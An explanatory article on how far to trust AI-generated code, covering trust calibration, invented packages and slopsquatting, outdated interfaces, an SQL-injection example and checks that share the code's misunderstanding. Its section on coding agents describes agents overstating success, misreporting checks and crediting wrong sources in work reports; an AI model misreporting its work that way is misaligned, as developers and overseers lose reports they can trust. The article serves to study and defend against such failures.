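# Checking AI-generated code: how much to trust it, and what a person must know to judge it

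## What does it mean to trust generated code the right amount?

AI coding assistants are programs that write source code in response to a request in ordinary language or to code already typed. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The model takes the request and some of the surrounding project, and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. Unlike older completion tools, which drew on fixed rules and documentation, a language model can produce code that exists in no code base (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*).

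That procedure doesn't compare the code with what its users need. A function that drops the last day of every month can have the same tidy names, sensible comment and structure as one that includes it, since both resemble code the model has learned from. Running the code exposes only mistakes that cause a failure or a result that somebody recognises as wrong. This is a particular problem for scientists like those O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) surveyed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. Such people often program to explore data or to simulate systems that nobody can observe directly, so they don't know beforehand what the right result looks like. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the code, and on what grounds.

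### What reaches the person

The decision differs between kinds of tools. Inline completion shows a suggestion at the cursor in faint "ghost text", from the rest of a line to a whole function, and the programmer accepts, rejects or edits it. The programmer sees every line, though often for only a moment. A chatbot replies in a conversation, usually with a block of code and some explanation generated by the same model, and the programmer copies the code into the project.

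A coding agent edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. The person may receive a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone reviews before merging it. The agent may also have written the summary and tests that come with it. Or the change may take effect before anyone has looked at it.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a patch that repairs a failing test. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it has a chance to catch a mistake. If an agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle mistake may stay hidden until the software fails in use, and the agent goes on to make its next decision unsupervised. The second case therefore calls for stronger evidence before the patch is accepted, even though the code is identical. The paper's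 framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested on working teams, but this point doesn't depend on such a test.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. The standard account, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as an attitude: a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help with some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The paper places trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow.

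For generated code, trust is a person's belief that the assistant's code will do what is needed. (Lee and See would put belief one step before trust, but the distinction matters little for code.) Reliance is what the person does with the code: accept, edit, check or reject it.

Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they trust little. A programmer with a deadline and an unfamiliar library could be in that position.

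Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant. Here it means how reliably the assistant produces correct code for a given task, so an assistant may deserve trust for one kind of task and not for another.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with that reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. They add two further requirements that matter a good deal for code. One is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A developer whose trust barely moves between a task the assistant nearly always gets right and a task it gets right half the time has poor resolution. The other is specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A developer with high specificity might accept routine file handling after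 a glance and go slowly over code that several processes run at once, and would think again after the vendor replaced the underlying model. (All this concerns the person. Whether a model's own stated confidence matches how often it is right is a separate question, known as confidence calibration.)

Poor calibration can do damage in both directions. The usual terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance on automation misuse and neglect or underuse of it disuse. Lee and See cite cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper mill operators refused automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when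 designers and managers automate a job without regard to how this affects the performance of the people left in it. The person using an assistant, then, does not always choose how far to rely on it.

For a single piece of code, overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it or needlessly redoing it when it is right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) applies both terms to the review of pull requests by AI agents, where a reviewer can approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence for it. A person can avoid one of these errors simply by accepting everything or rejecting everything, so Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter standard from earlier work, under which relying appropriately means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

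### Why the acceptance rate is a poor measure

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) argues against measuring trust by the number of suggestions people accept, which an assistant's vendor can record. The critical review, published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in April 2026, covered 2,670 full papers from five leading software engineering conferences and journals, published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 58 had "trust" in the title or abstract. One of the 58 referred to an established model of trust, and three defined the term. In information systems, a neighbouring field, 20 of the 24 research papers examined used an established model. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the samples are small and Google Scholar's ranking determined which information systems papers came up.

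Baltes and colleagues also say that several papers with co-authors at companies that gain from wider adoption treat a high acceptance rate as trust. They do not say how many, and the criticism does not apply to all research involving such companies. For example, Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft Research, define trust as an attitude and distinguish it from reliance. Where the criticism does apply, it is serious, because people also accept code when they are short of time or when little depends on it. Even if acceptance did track trust, it would not show whether the assistant had earned that trust.

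Acceptance is an imperfect measure even of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to cases in which a person's own judgement already agrees with the output. A programmer who accepts a line they were already about to type is not relying on the assistant. The measurement problem extends well beyond software. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical experiment, in which researchers make a tool more or less trustworthy and then measure how much people rely on it. Researchers have used how often people follow the tool's predictions to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts are distinct.

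Most software teams have code review, automated tests and other checks after the code is written. A developer who doubts a suggestion may therefore accept it anyway, assuming that the tests will catch any problem. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering". The developer is then relying on the checks, though perhaps nobody has asked whether they can detect this sort of error. The harm from a mistake also tends to come late and to fall on someone else, such as a reviewer or a security team, so accepting doubtful code can feel safer to the individual than it is for the organisation.

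### Three developers

To see how low trust differs from calibrated trust, suppose an assistant offers each of three developers the same 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Developer A accepts all of them. Developer B accepts 81 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Developer C accepts 63 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones.

| Developer (illustrative) | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Share of accepted suggestions that are wrong |
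|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10% |
| B | 81 of 90 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2.4% |
| C | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 10% |

Only B's decisions depend on whether the code is right. C accepts the smallest share of suggestions, 70% compared with 83% for B and 100% for A, but accepts right and wrong code at the same rate, as a biased coin would. The code C accepts therefore has the same proportion of faulty suggestions as the code A accepts. C has fewer errors than A only because C accepts less code, which also means rejecting 27 good suggestions. C trusts the code less than A does, but that trust is no better calibrated.

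Counting correct decisions would miss this, because the count gives an accepted error the same weight as a needless rejection. A makes 90 correct decisions, B makes 89 (81 right suggestions accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected) and C makes 66, which puts A narrowly in front. Suppose, ignoring the time spent checking, that an accepted error does *k* times as much harm as a needless rejection. The total harm is then 10*k* for A, 2*k* + 9 for B and 7*k* + 27 for C. B does better than A when *k* exceeds 1.125, a low threshold for any code that matters. C does better than A only when *k* exceeds 9, and then rejecting all 100 suggestions, with a total harm of 90, would be better still. So no value of *k* makes C's kind of scepticism better than both accepting everything and rejecting everything.

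The example also shows why a good overall estimate is not enough. A may correctly believe that the assistant is right nine times in ten, but that belief doesn't help A find the ten bad suggestions. Raees and Papangelis make the related point that people using a highly accurate system can score well merely by complying with every recommendation.

It is hard to tell from this literature how well people in general manage what B does. Among 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who are a rather different population from professional programmers checking code.

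### Independent knowledge

B must be using independent knowledge to tell the good suggestions from the bad, meaning knowledge that did not come from the assistant. The assistant's fluency is no guide, because the wrong suggestions are fluent too. Independent knowledge can be a person's own understanding, such as knowing how a library behaves or what the business means by an "active customer". It can also be a written source that a person or team keeps outside the assistant, such as a specification, a library's official documentation, or a set of results worked out by hand.

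One way to judge whether a source is independent is to ask whether the same mistake could have shaped both the source and the code. Suppose an assistant reads "within 30 days" in a contract as 30 working days, writes a function on that basis and then writes a test for it. The test will pass because it repeats the misreading, and any explanation the assistant gives of its code will repeat it too. The contract is independent of the assistant, and so is a colleague who knows what the parties meant, unless the colleague got that answer from the same assistant.

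Chains of agents make the test harder to apply. V and colleagues draw on Ken Thompson, who pointed out in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compiler that built it. When one agent drafts the design, another writes the code and a third tests it, an assumption that was harmless in the draft becomes part of the code, and later agents treat it as settled. A developer who approved the design and never revisited it still depends on the first agent. Agreement among the three agents may therefore count as only one opinion, even when different companies made them.

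A person's own understanding can lose its independence in the same way. In a survey of software engineers, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most respondents rejected deploying generated code without review, but the engineers were increasingly turning to language models for information they might otherwise have sought from documentation, past experience or colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews with 14 scientists that suggest something similar: they often used the tools in place of documentation, and one way they checked the code was to ask the tool to explain it. What a developer learns this way may well be true, but it becomes independent knowledge only once the developer has confirmed it against something else, such as the library's documentation or its observed behaviour. Until then, a review that relies on it is partly checking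 the assistant's code against the assistant's own claims.

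## Which errors in generated code get past a compiler or a quick run?

A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can execute, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A quick run executes the program once or twice on whatever input is at hand. Together they catch most errors that stop a program, provided the run reaches the faulty line. They tend to miss code that finishes normally with a wrong result, and code with security flaws that an attacker could exploit. They also cannot show that an agent's account of its own work is false.

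The table puts the main kinds of error in order, from those that expose themselves to those that somebody has to go looking for.

| Error | What exposes it | When a quick run misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | The compiler or interpreter | Almost never |
| Invented package | A failed install or import | Somebody has registered the name |
| Invented function or parameter | A type checker, or running the line | The run skips the line, or the library ignores parameters it doesn't know |
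| Outdated interface | Running the line with the library version in use | The old call still works but now does something else |
| Wrong result | Comparison with a result known to be right | The input happens to give the right answer, or nobody knows the right answer |
| Insecure code | Hostile input, a security scanner or an expert reader | Nearly always |
| False report by an agent | The command log, the changed files, the deployed version | The code runs, but the claim about it is false |

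Many of these errors are code hallucinations, where the code refers to something that does not exist or assumes behaviour that the real library, system or domain does not have. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a cause of bugs rather than a separate type, because its effects overlap with the ordinary bug categories.

Their revised review covers 126 peer-reviewed studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs, where the code gave incorrect output or implemented the wrong feature. Stability bugs, which include crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain, appeared in 59% of the studies, syntax bugs in 48% and bugs in test code in 9%. These are shares of studies, not of errors, so a paper that found one syntax error counts the same as a paper that found thousands. The studies also examined a mix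 of models, with 85% covering the GPT family in versions going back to GPT-2.

The review cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who said syntax errors were among the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, none of which necessarily stops a program from running.

### Invented packages

Programs in Python and JavaScript usually depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A developer installs them with a single command from a public registry, PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a reference in generated code to a package that is not in the registry. Ordinarily it is about the easiest error to notice (the name here is a placeholder):

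```text
pip install NAME-OF-INVENTED-PACKAGE
ERROR: No matching distribution found for NAME-OF-INVENTED-PACKAGE
```

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large measurement of how often this happens. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. Half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Because code alone doesn't show which packages it needs, the researchers collected any install commands, then asked the model that wrote each sample to list the packages, once from the code and once from the original prompt. They checked the names against the packages in the registries as of January 2024.

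The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. These are percentages of the packages named, not of code samples. The models named almost four packages per sample, so the two measures could differ considerably.

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) used yet another unit, the share of prompts that produced at least one invented package. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 3.52% in Python, 1.76% in JavaScript and 10.99% in Rust. Because the units differ, the Python figure does not show an improvement on 5.2%.

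Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the names reappeared every time, and 39% never did. Most of the invented names are not misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, while nearly half differed from the closest one by six characters or more. 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages.

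Training can make a model invent fewer packages, but it can also make the model worse at writing code. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one open model, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, on answers from which they had removed the invented packages. Its rate of inventing packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard coding test, also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

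### What changed by 2026

The gap between commercial and open models seems to have closed among the leading ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the 2024 prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The figures here come from the preprint's fourth version (November 2026), which replaces the numbers in all earlier versions.

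Across 199,840 responses from five models, the share of package mentions that referred to invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate was 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with publicly downloadable weights. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

Churilov also reports the share of responses containing at least one invented package, which ranged from 2.15% to 3.39%. GPT-5.4-mini, the worst model on the other measure, is the best on this one, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts or returned no usable code for them, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. A team comparing models would need to decide which rate matters to it before looking at the ranking.

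Deciding that a package doesn't exist takes care, because a name missing from last year's list may have an owner today, and a correct import statement may use a different name from the package that supplies it. For instance, `import yaml` works after installing PyYAML. Churilov set aside the import names that a published mapping could match to real packages, then looked up each remaining name in the live registry by two separate methods and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if none of the four lookups found it. If the methods disagreed, its status was unknown. For names that did exist by November, Churilov compared the package's creation date with the time of the response. The model had been right if the package was older, but if it was newer, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterwards.

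This makes the 2026 figures fairly reliable for describing what these five models did in April. The comparison with 2024 is less reliable, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models to list packages, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. Churilov is an independent researcher working alone.

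The study also took one response per prompt, without letting models look anything up. A coding agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, so the invented name may never reach the developer. Churilov did not measure how often that happens.

### Slopsquatting

Anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews uploads by newcomers. This makes slopsquatting possible, in which an attacker finds out which package names models tend to invent, publishes malicious code under one of them, and waits for a model to recommend it. Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package, but it exploits the model's mistakes instead of the developer's typos.

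Package names that several models invent are the most useful to an attacker. In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of the 2026 models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker could not register all of them, because the registries prohibit some names and reserve others. Four of the JavaScript names, for example, are in an organisation's section of npm, where outsiders cannot publish.

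Attackers seem slow to claim these names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, or roughly 1%, had owners. At least one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some owners may be researchers or defenders reserving a name to keep attackers out.

The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally online from 30 April 2026 until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names makes them more likely to be registered. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. But with so few published names, the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

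The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A failed install can reveal that a package name was invented, but a successful one shows only that somebody has published something under that name. The same generated line can fail one week and install malware the next. Even trying the install is risky, because installing a Python or JavaScript package can itself run the publisher's code. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, comparing names with the registry doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker may have registered the invented name. Tools that block invented packages therefore need to check more than whether the name exists. An agent could increase the risk, because once the name is registered, it no longer gets the error that would have prompted it to choose another package, and it carries on with the attacker's code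 installed.

### Invented functions and outdated interfaces

A reference can also be wrong inside a package that exists, or inside the language's own library. How soon this comes to light depends partly on the language. This short Rust program won't compile:

```rust
fn main() {
    let worker = thread::spawn(|| println!("working"));
    worker.join().unwrap();
}
```

The program uses the `thread` module from Rust's standard library but lacks the line that imports it, `use std::thread;`. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found this mistake repeatedly in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. They gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and checked every reference to a crate, Rust's name for a package. They flagged 22.23% of the 48,494 references as hallucinated.

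That rate measures something different from the lower Python and JavaScript figures. In 45.47% of the flagged cases, the model had treated an existing module as a separate crate. Some of the rest may be errors in reading the code, since several of the most frequent "invented crates" are the names of ordinary Rust types, such as `HashSet`, with a stray letter in front. Most of these errors stop a build. The security risk is also less direct, because naming a crate in Rust source code doesn't download it. The developer or a tool must list it in a separate project file too.

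Python gives less protection, because it doesn't check a call until it runs it:

```python
def sort_orders(orders, newest_first=False):
    if newest_first:
        return sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o["date"], descending=True)
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o["date"])
```

Python's `sorted` function has no `descending` parameter; the real one is `reverse`. If generated code uses `descending` only to list the newest orders first, a quick run with the default setting still returns a correctly sorted list. The error appears only when somebody chooses newest-first order, unless a type checker, which compares each call with the function's definition, finds it sooner. Some functions raise no error for an invented option. JavaScript's built-in `fetch` has no `timeout` option and ignores options it doesn't recognise, so `fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 })` runs without the five-second limit.

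Gao and colleagues count invented functions and parameters as functional bugs, so their review gives no separate rate for them. They also note that few of the studies explicitly identified hallucination as the cause of the bugs they reported.

An outdated interface once existed in the form the model uses. This line tidies a column of names with pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis:

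```python
names = names.str.replace(r"\s+", " ")
```

Before version 2.0, pandas treated `\s+` as a pattern meaning "one or more spaces", so the line reduced each run of spaces to one. Since version 2.0, pandas by default looks for the literal characters `\s+`, finds none and returns the names unchanged, with no error message. Two records for the same customer that differ only in spacing will stay separate, and any count of customers will be too high. Other old calls fail at once, such as the `append` method for tables, which version 2.0 removed.

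A model doesn't know what is in documentation published after its training unless someone supplies it. Spracklen and colleagues saw this effect with Python packages, which all 16 models invented more often when the prompt concerned questions or packages popular in the previous year. They did not test for outdated calls, but the same gap in knowledge could well produce them.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

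Gao and colleagues reproduce a Java function by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. It should return the smallest number of changes that make a list alternate between two different values, as in 1, 2, 1, 2:

```java
public static int minimumOperations(int[] nums) {
    int n = nums.length;
    int[] dp = new int[n];
    dp[0] = 0; dp[1] = 1;
    for (int i = 2; i < n; i++) {
        dp[i] = dp[i-1] + 1;
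        if (nums[i] == nums[i-2])
            dp[i] = Math.min(dp[i-2] + 1, dp[i]);
    }
    return dp[n-1];
}
```

The function compiles and correctly returns 1 for both [1, 1] and [1, 1, 1], so a developer might reasonably stop testing there. But the fourth line treats the first two numbers as always needing a change, without checking whether they are equal, so the function can never return 0 for a list of two or more numbers, even one like [1, 2] that already alternates.

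The developer can expose the error with an input that the code handles badly and whose correct answer they already know. They don't need to understand the algorithm, only to think of trying a list that needs no changes. Testing is harder when the mistake concerns a convention of the field the code is written for. One smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement on a blockchain) gave its amounts in the cryptocurrency Ether although the lease it was based on used US dollars, and a test written in Ether would have passed.

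Generated tests can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe tests that pass even though the code is incorrect, most often because of a faulty assertion, the line of a test that specifies the expected result.

### Insecure code

Insecure code can give the right answer to every honest user. This Python line looks up a customer's orders in a database:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'")
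```

With an ordinary name such as Alice, the line returns Alice's orders. But it pastes whatever the user typed into the database command, so someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` changes the command's meaning and receives everyone's orders. The safe version passes the name to the database separately from the command. A quick run with Alice gives the same result for both versions, and a developer who has never heard of this attack has no reason to try anything else.

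Gao and colleagues still cite a 2022 paper by Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code they obtained from GitHub Copilot. That figure describes an early version of one tool. Gao and colleagues add that more recent work found Copilot still often produced insecure code after it gained a filter against it. But they leave studies mainly about security to other reviews, so their own percentages can't show whether security flaws are more or less common than other errors.

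### False reports by coding agents

A coding agent that has worked for an hour usually ends with a report of what it changed and what it checked. For many developers that report is the main basis for accepting the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, open with the case of an agent that a developer had asked to fix missing-table errors in a database. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and reported that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program needed them. In simplified form, the routine did this:

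```python
for chunk in schema_sql.split(";"):
    chunk = chunk.strip()
    if not chunk or chunk.startswith("--"):
        continue
    db.execute(chunk)
```

The loop skipped any chunk that started with `--`, which marks a comment in SQL, the database's language. Every chunk in the file had a comment above its instruction to create a table, so the loop skipped them all. The code ran without reporting an error but created no tables. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors as before, and the agent found the cause only after the developer challenged it.

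To estimate how common such reports are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took at most one report from each session and excluded those that were out of scope or impossible to classify, which left 435. One researcher checked each report's claims against the earlier conversation and the record of commands and results, and another verified the judgements. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

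"Unfaithful" covers claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support, so some of the 162 reports may have turned out to be true. But the researchers did not count a claim against a report merely because the agent had run no test or because they couldn't resolve the claim. The developers worked on public projects and had chosen to log their sessions. Companies with stricter release procedures might see a different rate.

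In a separate sample, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from cases in which a developer had challenged an agent's report and the agent had then admitted the problem. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of the claims, misreported an observation (such as the result of a check) in 13.3%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source in 8.3%. Some claims fell into more than one group. The percentages cover only claims that a developer noticed and an agent conceded, and overstated success may be prominent among them partly because a developer finds out when the feature doesn't work.

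When an agent wrongly reports success, the report is usually not an outright fabrication. In one session, an agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the developer wanted to update had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the developer that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A third ran a code checker but kept only the summary line, which gave the number of files checked and said that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean", although the checker can print that line even when it has found errors.

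In each of these sessions, something had succeeded, but the agent claimed more than that success established. The developer whose changes went to the wrong place needed to look at the pull request, because all 225 tests would have passed again if rerun. In the plugin session, the developer needed to start the plugin with the real service, and in the code checker session, the developer needed to read the checker's full output.

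Much of the evidence is in the log before the agent writes its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, the reports and the logs that preceded them, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.71% of the claims that the researchers had judged unfaithful. With instructions based on their classification of errors, it flagged 86.98%, and 90.93% of its alarms matched the researchers' judgement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, so the agreement could overstate its accuracy. A developer can read the same log directly. The agent chose which commands to run and how much of their output to keep, but the output itself came from the tools.

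## Why does checking need knowledge that did not come from the assistant?

To check code is to compare what it does with what it ought to do. Aviation rules, for instance, require a jet to keep 30 minutes of fuel in final reserve and a piston-engined aircraft 45. Suppose an assistant has the two figures the wrong way round and writes both a function and its test:

```python
def reserve_minutes(engine):
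    return 45 if engine == "jet" else 30

def test_reserve_minutes():
    assert reserve_minutes("jet") == 45
    assert reserve_minutes("piston") == 30
```

The test passes. If a developer who knew the rule corrected the function, the test would start to fail. The case for independent knowledge follows from examples like this one:

1. A check compares the code with a standard. Testers call whatever supplies the correct answer the test oracle. Here it is the pair of numbers in the test.
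2. The standard has to come from somewhere, such as the published rule, a pilot's memory or the assistant.
3. If it comes from the model that wrote the code, the check can repeat the code's mistake and pass, as with the misread contract deadline.
4. Catching a misunderstanding therefore takes an independent standard.

This applies less to slips, such as a mistyped variable name, because a model may well make one in the function but not in the test. Step 3 is also only a possibility, and finding out how often it happens takes experiments.

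### How often the mistake carries over

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (*On the risk of coding before testing*, 2026) collected programs that language models had written for standard programming tasks and that ran normally but gave some wrong outputs. They then had five models write tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in a conversation that already contained the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

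Tests based on both the task description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. When prompted to question and revise its own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced almost twice as many but still found fewer faults than it did from the description alone. The tests written after the faulty code executed 95% to 99% of its lines on average, so a team that looked only at coverage would have thought the code was well tested.

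Even the tests from a fresh conversation missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers chose these faults because they are hard to detect, so such tests should catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. The study also doesn't show how many of the misses came from a repeated misunderstanding and how many from weak tests.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 Java methods with real bugs, each with its later fix, and asked 11 models to write tests from either the buggy or the fixed version. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one treats the bug as correct behaviour. Given the buggy code, the models wrote more tests of this kind (3.84%) than tests that exposed the bug (2.98%). Given the fixed code, they wrote fewer tests of this kind (0.46%) and more that would have exposed the bug (8.51%).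 Someone looking for the bug doesn't have the fixed version, so the second pair of figures serves only as a comparison.

Part of the problem was that the models could see the buggy code. Zhao and colleagues had each model first describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code removed. The share of tests exposing the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share treating it as correct fell to 2.69%. Most of the improvement disappeared when the models were given both the description and the code. The models evidently could infer something about the intended behaviour from the method's name and surroundings, but the buggy code overrode that inference. So the independence of a check by the same model depends on what the model is given.

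### What a shared misunderstanding costs

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, 50 of them wrong, and can use either of two checks, neither of which ever rejects a good change. One check uses a separate standard and catches 80% of the errors. The other is based on the same misunderstanding that caused many of the errors, and catches 30%.

| Illustrative check | Errors caught | Errors let through | Changes that pass |
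|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standard | 40 | 10 | 960 |
| Shared misunderstanding | 15 | 35 | 985 |

The worse check has the higher pass rate, 98.5% against 96%, and the pass rate is often all a team sees. Repeating the checks widens the difference in missed errors. If a second separate check also catches 80% of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, 2 errors would remain. A second check with the same misunderstanding as the first could leave all 35.

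Real checks fall somewhere between the two. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes coincide, using 12 models and 224 contest problems whose statements leave little room for misreading. It combined several programs written for the same problem and took the majority answer for each output. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Many of the 12 models were small or old, but newer systems show a similar pattern.

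In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a specification for a missile-interception program. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

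Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that drop comes from one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the other 47 averaged about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote corrects a mistake made by only one program but not one made by the majority.

### When checking pays

A check also takes time, and the time may be worth more than the errors it finds. As a simple rule, checking pays when

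p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the change is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose an undetected error costs 20 hours. An expert needs a quarter of an hour to check a change and finds 80% of errors. A novice needs an hour and finds 20%.

| Illustrative, with L = 20 hours | Expert (d = 0.8, c = 0.25 hours) | Novice (d = 0.2, c = 1 hour) |
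|---|---|---|
| Hours saved by checking at p = 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Saving minus cost | +0.55 | −0.8 |
| Hours saved by checking at p = 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Saving minus cost | −0.09 | −0.96 |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 1.6% | 25% |

At an error rate of 5%, the expert should check and the novice should not. But skipping the check still leaves the novice with an expected loss of one hour per change (0.05 × 20). Checking would take an hour and reduce that loss only to 0.8 hours. Being more careful would lengthen the novice's check (*c*) and might do little for the chance of catching an error (*d*). Independent knowledge can improve both. For the fuel function, a novice with the published rule open could find the error in a minute or two.

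At an error rate of 1%, checking every change takes even the expert more time than it saves. Over 1,000 changes, it would take 250 hours and save 160. Without checking, ten wrong changes go through and waste 200 hours. The expert should still check any change where an error would waste more than about 31 hours, while for the novice the threshold is 500. As assistants improve, it therefore matters more to know which errors would waste a lot of time, and that too is knowledge about the business or field the code serves.

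An error rate of 5% is at least plausible. *Between the Commits* (2026), which examined AI responses during the development of one AI-written code base, found errors in about 6% of the parts that stated a checkable fact. Roughly one response in four or five contained an error, so the error rate *p* depends heavily on whether one counts parts or whole responses.

The novice may also get *p* wrong. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the novice finds 20% of the faults, the novice sees 10 and may conclude that the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The assistant seems more reliable to people who miss more of its faults. Rare errors make the estimate harder for everyone. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of correctly labelled examples needed to audit a model's confidence. If the audit has to be precise relative to the error rate, halving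 that rate quadruples the bound. Those labels have to come from somewhere other than the model.

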